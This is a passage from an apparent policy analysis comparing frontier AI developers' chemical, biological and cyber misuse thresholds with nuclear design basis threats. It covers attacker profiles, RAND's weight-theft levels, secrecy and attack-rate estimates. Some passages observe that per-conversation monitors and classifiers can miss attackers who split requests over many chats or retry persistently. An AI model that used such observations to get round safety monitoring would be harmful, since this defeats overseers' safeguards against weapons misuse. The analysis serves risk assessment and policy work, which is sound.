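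The definitions also differ on what stops an attacker who has no AI. For new weapons, Anthropic regards scarce expertise as the main barrier, and it assumes a team with enough money for that barrier to be decisive. Google DeepMind appears to assume that attackers have limited resources and that AI can make up for some of the shortage. Both assumptions could be right for different attackers. But a model can replace a specialist's advice more easily than it can replace a laboratory, so the same model might help the well-funded team Anthropic describes much more than it helps a poorer group.

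Meta considers access to materials, rather than expert information, the main obstacle to building nuclear weapons, and it has not set a nuclear threshold. OpenAI also points to the difficulty of obtaining fissile material and specialised equipment. Google DeepMind includes nuclear weapons in the same threshold as chemical and biological ones. But an attacker with low or medium resources would struggle to get the materials for a nuclear weapon however good the model's advice was, so for nuclear weapons the threshold's attacker profile may describe someone who could almost never succeed.

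In some frameworks, cost also matters before the company sets a threshold. OpenAI tracks a type of risk only if it meets several criteria, including one called "net new". The harmful outcome must be something that people cannot currently achieve without frontier AI "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". For example, if a large laboratory could already make a weapon for $50 million, a model that let a small group make it for $500,000 would meet this criterion because both the group and the price would be new.

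The net new criterion helps OpenAI decide which risks to track, but its definitions of High and Critical do not mention cost. Meta's criterion is almost identical, and OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's earlier framework informed its own criteria. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if each company had studied attackers separately and reached the same conclusion.

Most of the profiles also seem to describe people outside government. OpenAI explicitly links its High threshold to attacks by non-state actors, and Google DeepMind's limit on resources suggests the same focus. Anthropic's CB-2 team could work for a government, but a few million dollars would be a small budget for a state weapons programme. A likely reason for leaving states out is that a government with experienced weapons scientists would gain less from a model, though this does not apply to a government starting from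 scratch.

Meta says its scenarios take account of both state and non-state actors. In its published chemical and biological scenarios, Meta does not say which groups might work for a state, so a reader cannot tell how much taking account of state actors changes the profiles.

### Severe and significant harm

Two thresholds can assume the same attacker but differ in the level of harm. Google DeepMind's critical and tracked levels both assume low to medium resourced actors. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of the research organisation GovAI, notes that the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear levels differ only in whether the harm is "severe" or "significant". The framework does not explain how these differ in practice. The post still describes the tracked level as welcome because it makes the company assess risks before they become severe.

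An outside evaluator who knew exactly what a low to medium resourced actor could do still could not tell which level a model had reached. Anthropic's reference to COVID-19 and OpenAI's figure of thousands of deaths or grave injuries give the evaluator more guidance, but they set very different standards. A known chemical weapon that killed 5,000 people would meet OpenAI's general definition of severe harm but fall well short of the harm in CB-2. For its legal duties, OpenAI uses a lower standard of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

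### What each baseline leaves out

As written, anything the chatbots of 2023 could already do counts as new help under OpenAI's 2021 baseline for High but not under Anthropic's 2023 baseline for CB-2. The baselines also differ slightly in purpose, since OpenAI uses 2021 to measure how much a model helps a novice, while Anthropic uses 2023 to describe a world in which an expert team would still have to recruit a specialist.

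Moving the baseline from 2021 to 2023 may make little difference for the most serious attacks. In April 2025, OpenAI said its tests had so far shown that its most advanced models could not pose severe biological risks, even without safeguards. If that was true, the models of 2023 had added little towards a weapon of that severity. However, OpenAI was assessing its own models, and a small difference could matter for less severe attacks.

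Google DeepMind's baseline is not tied to a year and excludes only generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other material), so attackers can use any other tool that becomes available. If laboratory equipment became cheaper and easier to use, people could do more without generative AI, and the measured uplift from a model could fall. OpenAI's 2021 baseline would not change, so the same model could add less under Google DeepMind's definition than under OpenAI's.

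Meta's net new criterion excludes only "general-purpose AI", so an attacker in Meta's baseline may have specialised software for designing proteins. Google DeepMind's baseline would probably exclude that software if it used generative AI. The difference matters most for experts, who are most likely to be able to use such software.

Meta is also inconsistent about its baseline. The net new criterion uses what people could do without general-purpose AI as the baseline, but the control group in Meta's uplift studies may use "existing AI models". An outcome could therefore qualify as net new even if a study showed only a small benefit from Meta's latest model, because the control group already had a similar one.

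Anthropic's CB-1 threshold depends on whether a model can "significantly help" a beginner, but Anthropic does not state a baseline for what else the beginner may use. An evaluator who compares the model with a search engine could get a very different result from one who compares it with other companies' chatbots.

### People who might steal a model

Developers also describe attackers who might steal a model's weights. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, that ranks attackers from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the most capable states on their highest-priority operations). OC3 includes criminal syndicates and insiders, and OC4 covers the standard operations of leading state hacking agencies. Each class has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5.

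| Developer | What the model can do | Assumed thief | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1 | Opportunistic | Central controls on outside software and updates, among other precautions |
| Anthropic | CB-2 | Well-resourced and well-staffed | Roughly SL4, depending on the strongest plausible attackers |
| Anthropic | Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Includes teams backed by leading states, and insiders up to the chief executive | Roughly SL4, with strong internal controls |
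| Google DeepMind | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons at the critical level | Insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers | SL2 with added measures |
| Google DeepMind | Fully automate AI research teams | No particular profile | SL4, adopted across the industry |
| Meta | Contribute substantially to a catastrophic scenario | "Internal and external threat actors" | Stronger access controls |

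These are mostly recommendations, and Google DeepMind says its own will work only if the whole field applies them.

Google DeepMind bases its security level for weapons partly on who would use the model to make them. It argues that the people with low to medium resources who would gain most from the model are unlikely to have an OC3 group's ability to steal it. This is reasonable for a lone attacker, but a criminal group could steal the weights and sell them or post them online for others to use.

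Google DeepMind recognises that leaked weights could be highly damaging. Its recommended security level adds measures to SL2 against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, such as background checks and a dedicated insider-threat team. These measures cover much of what its argument about weapon-makers omits.

In May 2025, Anthropic gave a different reason for limiting which thieves it had to stop. Its security standard for the models it then considered dangerous did not cover sophisticated insiders or insiders controlled by a state. Its weapons scenario involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and it thought a widely shared jailbreak was more likely than theft to lead to that. Because this argument depends on there being many attackers, it does not work for CB-2, where a single team with a stolen model could be enough. Anthropic's recommendation for that threshold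 is much more demanding.

Anthropic describes the strongest attackers in its threshold for automated AI research. A model reaches this threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI-driven research dramatically speeds up progress. Anthropic reasons that all the other threats could then develop very quickly. It recommends that a developer show that using the model or stealing its weights would not make any users, including those backed by "top-tier states", significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

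SL4 may not be enough for that goal, because on RAND's scale, stopping the highest-priority operations of the most capable states requires SL5. Anthropic partly avoids the problem because developers or states within a credible system of governance would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. SL4 might be enough against the remaining attackers if the leading states joined such a system. Otherwise, the goal and the recommended security level would be hard to reconcile.

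This threshold also covers malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. Anthropic recommends dividing up access and monitoring staff so that even these people could not easily misuse the model. Anthropic itself plans to keep central records of all critical AI development and search them for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. But under the same policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the company's risk assessments are adequate. Anthropic plans an outside review of its risk reports at this threshold, which would give someone outside the chief executive's control a chance to object publicly.

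## What the actor profiles leave unspecified

The developers' thresholds describe attackers mainly by skill and, in some cases, money. A nuclear threat statement covers more features, and the people who design a site's protection need most of them. In the table below, the nuclear column draws on the IAEA's guide and the public American rule. The AI column draws on the four developers' descriptions of people who would use a model to make chemical or biological weapons.

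| Feature | Nuclear threat statement | AI profiles of weapon-makers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | Given to operators, withheld from the public | No figure. Meta refers to small cells, Anthropic to "individuals or groups" |
| Money | A heading in the IAEA's guide | Millions of dollars at CB-2. Otherwise a word such as "low" or "extensive", or nothing |
| Time | Not in the public rule | Not given |
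| Equipment and materials | Weapons, explosives, vehicles | Mostly not given. Part of OpenAI's Critical level assumes laboratory equipment |
| Insider help | Passive, active or both | Not given, except for people who might steal a model |
| Tactics | Force, stealth or deception, in one group or several | Anthropic mentions jailbreaks and stolen weights, with little detail |
| Persistence | "Dedicated" attackers | Anthropic expects attackers to keep adapting, but gives no number of attempts |
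| Motive | A heading in the IAEA's guide | Mostly implied by the harm. OpenAI mentions terrorism |
| Tolerance of detection or death | Willing to kill or be killed | Not given |

The public nuclear rule doesn't specify how much time the attacker has either, but the omission matters less there. An attack on a plant may last minutes, and the operator can work out from its own barriers how long each step would take. Making a weapon can take months. Someone with a year can spread their questions over hundreds of conversations, each harmless by itself. A monitor that checks one conversation at a time could miss them, so the designer has to decide how long to keep records and how to link them.

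Persistence raises a similar problem. A classifier that misses one request in a hundred will usually stop someone who tries twice, but is unlikely to stop someone who tries a thousand times.

An attacker's equipment and materials determine which of his problems a model could solve. If he has a laboratory, evaluators can concentrate on problems that arise during the work, such as finding out why a procedure failed. If he doesn't, they also need to know whether the model could help him find one. A friend at a chemical supplier could make the model's advice more useful by getting him the ingredients. An insider at the AI company might give him access to internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product. Anthropic's recommendations cover such tools, but only at its threshold for automated AI research.

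An attacker's motive affects how easily he can change plans. Blocking one kind of help may achieve little against someone who wants to cause mass harm by any means, because he can switch to whichever weapon the model helps with most, whereas someone fixed on a single agent has fewer alternatives. According to a TIME article, the field concentrates too much on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglects other scenarios. The IAEA's process, by contrast, allows for several types of adversary, each with its own motives and abilities.

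An attacker's willingness to die also matters. A person who expects to die in the attack has little reason to fear that the police will trace his account afterwards. Records of his conversations would help only if someone acted on them before the attack. He might also accept a risk of poisoning himself that would make a more cautious person give up.

Zhang proposes that developers specify such details before they test a model, much as medical researchers register the plan of a trial before seeing its results. The proposal sets tiers for six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. These tiers would fill many of the gaps in the table, but they do not cover motive or willingness to die.

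### Two readings of "novice"

When deciding whether a model would significantly help a novice with a basic technical background, one designer might picture a person working alone for a month, while another might picture five people with the same training who rent a laboratory for a year. Anthropic's wording for CB-1 fits both readings, and OpenAI's definition of a novice doesn't rule out either.

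Suppose that the hardest step in making the weapon succeeds once in a thousand attempts without the model and once in a hundred with it. The lone novice has time for two attempts, and the group has time for 25. If *q* is the chance of success in each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

| Assumed attacker | Chance without the model | Chance with the model | Uplift |
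|---|---|---|---|
| One person, two attempts | 0.2% | 2.0% | 1.8 percentage points |
| Five people, 25 attempts | 2.5% | 22.2% | 19.7 percentage points |

If the company counts an increase of ten percentage points as significant, the first designer will conclude that the model is below the threshold and the second that it is above. They may agree completely about the quality of the model's answers. (These figures are made up, and a real group would learn from its failures, so its attempts would not be independent.)

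Always assuming the larger group can hide a large uplift to a lone novice, so it is not necessarily the cautious choice. Suppose the step is easier, with a 10 percent chance of success per attempt without the model and 20 percent with it. The group now succeeds about 93 percent of the time without the model and almost always with it, so its uplift is only 7 percentage points. The lone novice's chance rises from 19 to 36 percent, an uplift of 17 points. This time the designer who assumed the weaker attacker finds that the model has crossed the threshold. To understand what "below the threshold" means, an outsider therefore has to know which attackers the company considered.

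### RAND's five levels of attacker

Fuller profiles are possible, at least for people who might steal a model's weights. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and gives approximate upper limits on the staff, time and money behind one operation. The security levels that Anthropic and Google DeepMind cite are based on these definitions.

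| Level | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | $1,000 | None |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access to the company |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, no access to the company |
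| OC3, insiders | For example, a senior researcher | Not given | Much less than the outside group | Significant access to sensitive resources |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

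The matching security levels offer less certain protection towards the top. A system at SL1 "can likely thwart" amateurs, and one at SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by leading state agencies. RAND says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. The NRC's "high assurance" is a firmer standard but applies to a weaker adversary, because the NRC does not expect plants to stop every attack a state could mount.

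To choose safeguards for each level of attacker, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at AI companies. It listed 38 methods that a thief might use, from exploiting out-of-date software to an armed break-in. It combined the experts' views into a score from 1 to 5 for how feasible each method was for each level of attacker. It then generally assigned each defence to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the method it was meant to stop. Eight methods scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company worried only about criminals could leave out defences aimed solely at those eight. A designer can't make a similar choice about misuse from the wording of CB-1 or High.

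RAND's scale is still crude. It combines skill, staff, money and access into one ranking, so a rich amateur doesn't fit neatly into any level. It puts gangs and disgruntled employees at the same level because defending against them takes a similar investment, although the defences only partly overlap. The experts also disagreed much more about OC4 and OC5 than about weaker attackers. Several said that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

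The staff numbers may also be going out of date. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprinted them unchanged, but the think tank IFP expects AI models to make attackers with few resources increasingly capable. If ten people with AI agents could do the work of a hundred, a group the size of OC3 would have some of the capacity of OC4. Because the definitions include numbers, readers can at least see which ones to revise.

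The five levels are a set of options, whereas a design basis threat is a choice from such a set that operators must follow. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let each organisation choose which attacker to defend against and describe only the protection it would then need.

### Why a thief is easier to describe than a weapon-maker

A thief after a model's weights has one target, and the developer controls it. RAND notes that the weights of leading models take up terabytes and that most uses do not require reading the whole file. The developer can therefore limit how the weights can be copied and watch for large transfers. Hackers have also used the vast majority of the listed methods in real attacks on other organisations, so analysts have plenty of evidence about what works.

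A thief who has a model's weights needs little besides computing power and the model's architecture to misuse it, and he may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. Analysts can therefore treat the theft as the event to prevent. For someone making a weapon, getting useful answers from the model is only an early step, because he still has to find materials and do practical work that the developer cannot see. He can also choose among many weapons, each requiring different steps, and analysts have far fewer past cases to learn from.

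Even for thieves, the attacker levels are less useful when the target is harder to define. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques that make AI systems better. These can leak through a conversation or a glance at a screen. The list of attack methods grew to 44, and the experts worried most about human intelligence, such as bribery and careless talk. They thought even amateurs could use some of the methods, because these depended more on the company's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. The levels could still be applied, but they were less help in deciding which defences a company could safely leave out.

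An attack on a nuclear site, like the theft of model weights, has a fixed target. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025) draws on two meetings between AI developers and nuclear security experts, and divides an attack into choosing a target, planning and gaining skills, and carrying it out. Participants expected AI to help most with the first two stages, for example by combining public documents to find a site's weak points. Some doubted that the newest models added much, because older software could already sift large amounts of data.

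A developer worried about nuclear sites could start from the adversary that plants already have to defeat, and ask whether its model would let a weaker group do the same things. But the details of that adversary are secret, and Lackner and Kara found little contact between the two professions. States also set their own level of unacceptable radiological harm, so the answer could differ between countries.

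### Attackers stronger than the profile

A nuclear operator knows, at least roughly, which adversaries are the state's responsibility. None of the AI profiles compared above divides responsibility between the company and the state in this way. Anthropic's standard for CB-2 is the strongest plausible attackers, so it rises whenever a stronger attacker becomes plausible. Nobody has agreed to deal with the attackers a company cannot stop.

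Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI that can automate research, and it plans ambitious security research into stopping the world's best-resourced attackers. For CB-2, it intends to identify the most worrying routes to a new weapon and recommend to policymakers how to detect and respond to them. This would help a government prepare, but it leaves open when the government would take over.

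The thresholds do not specify who should act if a state weapons programme uses a model, or on what evidence. This question has already come up. Zhang reports that in February 2026, after extensive tests, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. If such a programme used a model through a front company, the developer might be able to detect suspicious questions, while an intelligence agency might know who owned the company.

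For theft, the line might fall around SL4. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some measures at the two highest levels may be impossible without government help. RAND's list of methods also includes a military takeover, which no company's guards could reasonably be expected to stop. But a line based on what a company can manage would have the same problem as the NRC's principle about private guards, because someone would have to decide what was reasonable.

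A company's own government may also be the attacker. RAND mostly assumes that a foreign government tries to copy the weights in secret, but it warns that companies would find protecting them much harder in a country whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for operations on their own soil. A design basis threat leaves adversaries stronger than those it describes to the state, so it offers such a company little help.

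Without an agreed line, a company can decide for itself whether an attack warrants government involvement. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the policy institute IAPS, cites a significant breach at OpenAI in 2023. OpenAI did not notify the authorities because it judged that the attacker was acting alone and had no links to a foreign government. OpenAI may have been right, but a government agency would have been better placed to check.

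### Secrecy and restricted annexes

A developer could reply that it keeps its profiles vague on purpose, because precise ones might help attackers or soon go out of date. Anthropic gives little advance detail on its evaluations and says its approach leaves room for flexibility, though it hopes to become more specific. RAND accepts that companies have information about threats they cannot responsibly publish. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O’Brien and colleagues (2023) proposed a shared catalogue of the ways people misuse AI models, but advised the catalogue's owners to consider limiting public access.

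The NRC faces the same danger, but its inspectors can test plants against the details in its restricted documents, and GAO's auditors could read them. The need for secrecy therefore justifies keeping the public profile vague, but not the lack of a detailed profile that an outsider can check. AI companies may well have detailed profiles internally. RAND objects to relying on these alone because one security team's idiosyncratic view could affect people far beyond the company.

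Some details would also be safer to publish than others. Much of the description of the assumed attackers, such as five novices working for a year, could be public because it would give real attackers no help with chemistry. RAND has published staff numbers and budgets for its assumed thieves since 2024. The number of suspicious requests a company tolerates before closing an account belongs in a restricted annex, because attackers who knew it could stop just short of the limit and open another account.

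Anthropic's risk reports already have something like a restricted annex. Anthropic may remove sensitive details from the public version, but it promises to acknowledge each redaction and try to explain it briefly. At least 200 employees receive the full report. When Anthropic commissions a full external review, the reviewer sees almost everything and comments publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.

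But that review is mandatory only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the redactions would keep readers from meaningfully assessing Anthropic's conclusions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review in other cases. Anthropic selects the reviewers with the trust's approval. They can criticise the company's assumptions about attackers but cannot specify an adversary that its safeguards must defeat.

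Secrecy can also keep information from the developers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) gives the sensitivity of nuclear information as one reason it is unclear which safeguards to build. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that governments must help test safeguards because so much knowledge about weapons of mass destruction is classified. For nuclear weapons, the government may therefore have to supply the annex. Redaction may also become less reliable. Lackner and Kara report concern that AI models could help attackers fill in the missing parts of public documents.

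The risk that profiles will go out of date is a weaker reason to keep them vague. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so it could presumably revise an outdated profile too. A profile can also leave out the details that change fastest. The 2024 version of *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks* calls MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' methods, a "mid-level adversary model". The catalogue describes behaviour in enough detail to match it with defences, but generally enough to apply to many systems.

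### Proposals for an official description

A search found no published proposal to adopt a design basis threat for AI under that name. The closest proposals mainly concern attacks on developers' own systems, so they would describe thieves more fully than weapon-makers.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the US president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector (ARI 2026). Under its plan, Congress would let the executive branch set security baselines and build its capacity to share threat information. A baseline could describe an attacker, but it could also just list required measures. IFP's proposal specifies the attacker indirectly by calling for a national effort to reach SL5 and so withstand top-priority state operations, but it would leave the weaker attackers in most misuse thresholds as vague as they are now.

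In July, NIST, the US standards agency, released a draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) for comment. It identifies threats and security gaps and makes basic recommendations. Such an analysis could inform a design basis threat, but someone would still have to choose an adversary and require companies to defeat it.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) contains the proposal that shares the most features with the nuclear system. The paper examines seven American systems for enforcing security standards, including the nuclear one, and outlines several options for AI. In the strictest, Congress would create an institute to oversee developers of high-risk models. The standards would include goals for protection against state attackers. Companies would submit security plans for the institute to approve and inspect, and the government would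 run penetration tests. If a company failed to comply, the institute could penalise it or suspend its operations.

This option would make defending against a described attacker a legal duty, but Mitch and colleagues outline the protection goals without specifying how many attackers there would be or how much money and time they would have. They expect this option to be the most secure of those they consider and the most expensive for the industry. An industry-run certificate would be cheaper, but they think its requirements would probably be weaker, because companies could refuse to join if the standard were too demanding.

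## Uplift and the missing attack rate

Uplift doesn't measure how many such people there are or how often they try, and even a fuller actor profile would leave this out. A developer deciding which kind of attacker to worry about most also needs an attack rate, or at least a guess.

### Expected harm from several kinds of attacker

Analysts often measure risk as expected yearly harm, the average harm per year over a very long time. For each type of attacker, they multiply four quantities: the number of people of that type (*N*), the attempts each makes per year (*a*), the chance that an attempt succeeds (*p*) and the harm that a success causes (*C*). They then add up the results for all the types:

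expected yearly harm = Σ (*N* × *a* × *p* × *C*).

The attack rate is *N* × *a*. A misuse threshold concerns only the rise in *p* for one type of attacker, and the definitions of CB-1, CB-2, High and Critical give no figure for *N* or *a*. CSIS lists what capability tests should measure, including the attacker, the bottleneck the model removes and the change in speed or required expertise, but it also leaves out *N* and *a*.

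An invented example shows how much can depend on the missing numbers. Suppose 10 million novices together make one serious attempt a year, and a new model raises the chance that an attempt succeeds from 0.1 to 1 percent. Expert teams together make one attempt a century, and the model raises their chance of success from 10 to 40 percent. A successful attack by an expert team does 100 times as much harm as one by a novice.

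| Attackers | Attempts per year | Rise in chance of success | Harm per success | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1 | 0.9 percentage points | *C* | 0.009*C* |
| Expert teams | 0.01 | 30 percentage points | 100*C* | 0.3*C* |
| Novices, if they try 100 times as often | 100 | 0.9 percentage points | *C* | 0.9*C* |

The following cases use the same model, with the same test results, but different numbers of novice attempts a year. With one attempt, the model's help to expert teams adds about 33 times as much expected harm as its help to novices. The two are equal at about 33 attempts. With 100 attempts, the help to novices adds three times as much expected harm as the help to experts.

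Assuming that an attack takes place, as the Sandia formula allows, does not solve this problem. If the novice and the expert team each made one attempt, the model would add 0.009*C* through the novice and 30*C* through the expert team, so the experts would seem more than 3,000 times as important.

A model can also change the attack rate. People who would never have tried may now think they have a chance, and each attacker may be able to try more often. If novices' chance of success stayed at 0.1 percent but their attempts rose from one a year to 100, expected harm would rise a hundredfold with no uplift per attempt.

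### Arguments over estimating attack rates

The main argument for leaving attack rates out is that nobody knows them, especially for harms that, as OpenAI points out, have never happened.

A clean record is also weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose 50 years pass without a lone attacker causing an epidemic. If the true risk were 0.15 percent a year, the probability of such a record would be about 93 percent (0.9985⁵⁰). At 1 percent a year, it would still be about 60 percent (0.99⁵⁰). The record therefore does little to distinguish between the two risks, although one is almost seven times the other.

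Experts don't reliably supply the missing attack rate. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) reviews the long dispute over quantifying terrorism and notes that Matthew Bunn and John Mueller used similar models but reached vastly different conclusions about nuclear terrorism. Any estimate could also go out of date as attackers adapt.

What counts as an attempt is also unclear. Righetti estimates that, of the people willing to spend a month making a biological weapon, 32 percent would keep going for three months and only 8 percent for a year. Counting everyone who lasts a month would therefore give an attack rate about 12 times as high as counting only those who last a year. But in a survey he cites, the typical forecast implied that 63 percent of successes by science graduates would come from people who worked for at least a year. Combining the higher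 count of attempts with the success rate of the most persistent people would greatly overstate the risk.

The case for estimating rates anyway comes mainly from SaferAI, a research organisation. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, argue that developers' frameworks set thresholds for what models can do, which is the source of the risk, and not for the risk itself. Without an estimate of the risk, a developer can't tell how much its safeguards have reduced it or whether they are enough. Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. People can compare a forecast of a tenfold increase in damage with the losses of the following years, whereas a forecast of a "significant" increase is hard to prove wrong. This comparison works better for ransomware, with its many attacks every year, than for epidemics.

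The difficulties are good reasons to distrust any single figure for the attack rate, but weaker reasons not to publish a range. A developer that spends more on stopping novices than on stopping expert teams already assumes something about how often each will attack, and outsiders can't challenge an assumption they don't know.

### Probability in OpenAI's frameworks

OpenAI considers frequency when it describes the harm it wants to prevent, in cybersecurity as well as in its High threshold for biology and chemistry. It worries that a model at the High level for cybersecurity could increase the volume of existing attacks, so it is concerned about the number of attempts as well as their quality. It also assesses the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

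OpenAI is more explicit in its May 2026 governance framework. It says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and considers both when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It does not release a model if the risk is too high.

However, the tiers in that document describe what a model can do and, in some cases, for whom. They don't include attack rates. "Probability of harm" could mean the chance that one attempt succeeds or the chance that an attack causes harm in a given year, and the two can differ enormously. If OpenAI means the yearly chance, it must be assuming something about how often people attack.

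### Estimates for biological attacks

Righetti has tried to turn a test result into a yearly risk. He considers attacks in which one to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, engineer a virus that kills more than 10,000 people. He then imagines an AI model that enables another 10 percent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps attackers plan the operation.

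Righetti's count of potential attackers starts with the about 435,000 people who receive a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics in the United States each year. He multiplies this by the equivalent of 25 yearly cohorts, by the share of people who could spend at least $10,000, and by 3.5 to cover the rest of the world, which gives roughly 20 million people. He repeats the calculation for people with doctorates in laboratory biology and for everyone else with enough money.

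The table below multiplies his central estimates together. It does not yet account for people the authorities catch or viruses that fail to spread.

| Group | People | Attempts per year, without and with the model | Chance of making the virus, without and with the model | Viruses made per year, without and with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorates in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 0.045 and 0.045 | 20% and 40% | 0.009 and 0.018 |
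| Science graduates | 20 million | 0.6 and 1.2 | 1% and 11% | 0.006 and 0.132 |
| Others | 200 million | 2 and 4 | 0.1% and 1% | 0.002 and 0.04 |

The model reduces the share of viruses made by the small group with doctorates from about half to less than a tenth, because the graduates are far more numerous and gain far more from it. The graduates' chance of success rises 11-fold and their attempts double, so the number of viruses they make rises 22-fold. A developer that looked only at the chance of success would miss the doubling in attempts.

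The result is sensitive to the assumed rates. If graduates and others tried only a tenth as often with the model as Righetti assumes, people with doctorates would again account for about half of the viruses.

After allowing for the remaining steps, Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. He values the difference in deaths at about $100 billion. His 90 percent ranges for the yearly chance are wide, from 0.02 to 1.4 percent without the model and from 0.15 to 13 percent with it. Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave lower central estimates of 0.1 and 0.6 percent. But they were reviewing his analysis, so their broad agreement supports it less than separate estimates would have.

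Righetti concludes that a model with these abilities would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The 12,000 extra deaths are in the thousands, but they are a yearly average for an event that would happen in few years and kill far more people when it did. OpenAI's definition does not give a period, and a reader could easily take it to describe a single disaster rather than a yearly average. A company could count a rare but enormous attack as severe under either reading, but many small attacks would count only if the company added their harms together.

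The Forecasting Research Institute estimated the total risk directly in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI models gained several hypothetical abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

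These figures depend on an unstated attack rate. An expert who expects many incompetent attackers and one who expects a few skilled ones could both answer 0.3 percent, although they would want different safeguards.

A later survey of 77 forecasters by Parry, Williams and colleagues shows more clearly how much forecasters disagree. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* again reports a median of 0.3 percent for 2028, this time for an outbreak that caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The definition also included accidents, such as a laboratory leak. A quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005 percent or less and a quarter gave 1 percent or more, so the middle half of the answers spanned a factor of 200.

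The forecasters then learned that, in a laboratory trial, AI models from mid-2025 had given novices no significant help. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2 percent. Their answers also moved closer together, though they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial result.

Parry and colleagues also asked what would happen to the risk if novices with AI did much better in a future trial. The median estimate of the risk was 0.3 percent if 5 percent of them succeeded, 0.7 percent if 25 percent did, and 1.3 percent if half did. A fivefold rise in the success rate, from 5 to 25 percent, slightly more than doubled the estimate.

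The harm formula suggests a reason. Let *s* be the share of total risk that comes from novices. If their success rate rises fivefold and nothing else changes, total risk is multiplied by 1 + 4*s*, so a rise from 0.3 to 0.7 percent implies that *s* is about a third. The tenfold rise in success gives almost the same answer. The forecasters may therefore have thought that most of the risk came from accidents and already skilled people, or doubted that success in the trial would carry over to a real attack. If they also expected more novices to try, the implied share would be smaller still. This is only a rough calculation from median answers, but it suggests that a large uplift to novices need not mean an equally large increase in total risk.

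### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are common enough for analysts to use records of past cases. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states, and classified the attackers with RAND's five levels. For each kind of attack, they estimated the four quantities in the harm formula: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage in dollars. They kept the number of attackers separate from the attempts per attacker because AI could both attract new attackers and let existing ones work faster.

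They first estimated the risk without useful AI, using incident reports, police data and expert advice. Next, they asked how each quantity would change if a model could solve security tasks up to a given difficulty. For one case, ransomware attacks on smaller companies, nine security experts gave estimates with ranges, discussed them and then estimated again. A simulation drew thousands of values from these ranges to produce a spread of possible yearly losses.

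The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances of success. Their disagreement about the first three also grew as the imagined model became more capable. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100 percent, while the number of attackers has no such limit. Still, the experts agreed least about the part of the risk that developers' thresholds leave out.

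This work takes so much of the experts' time that Murray and colleagues used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts in the other eight cases. In the ransomware case, which had both human and simulated estimates, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but their quantity estimates were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts sometimes predicted increases in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did, so the results for the other cases may be too low.

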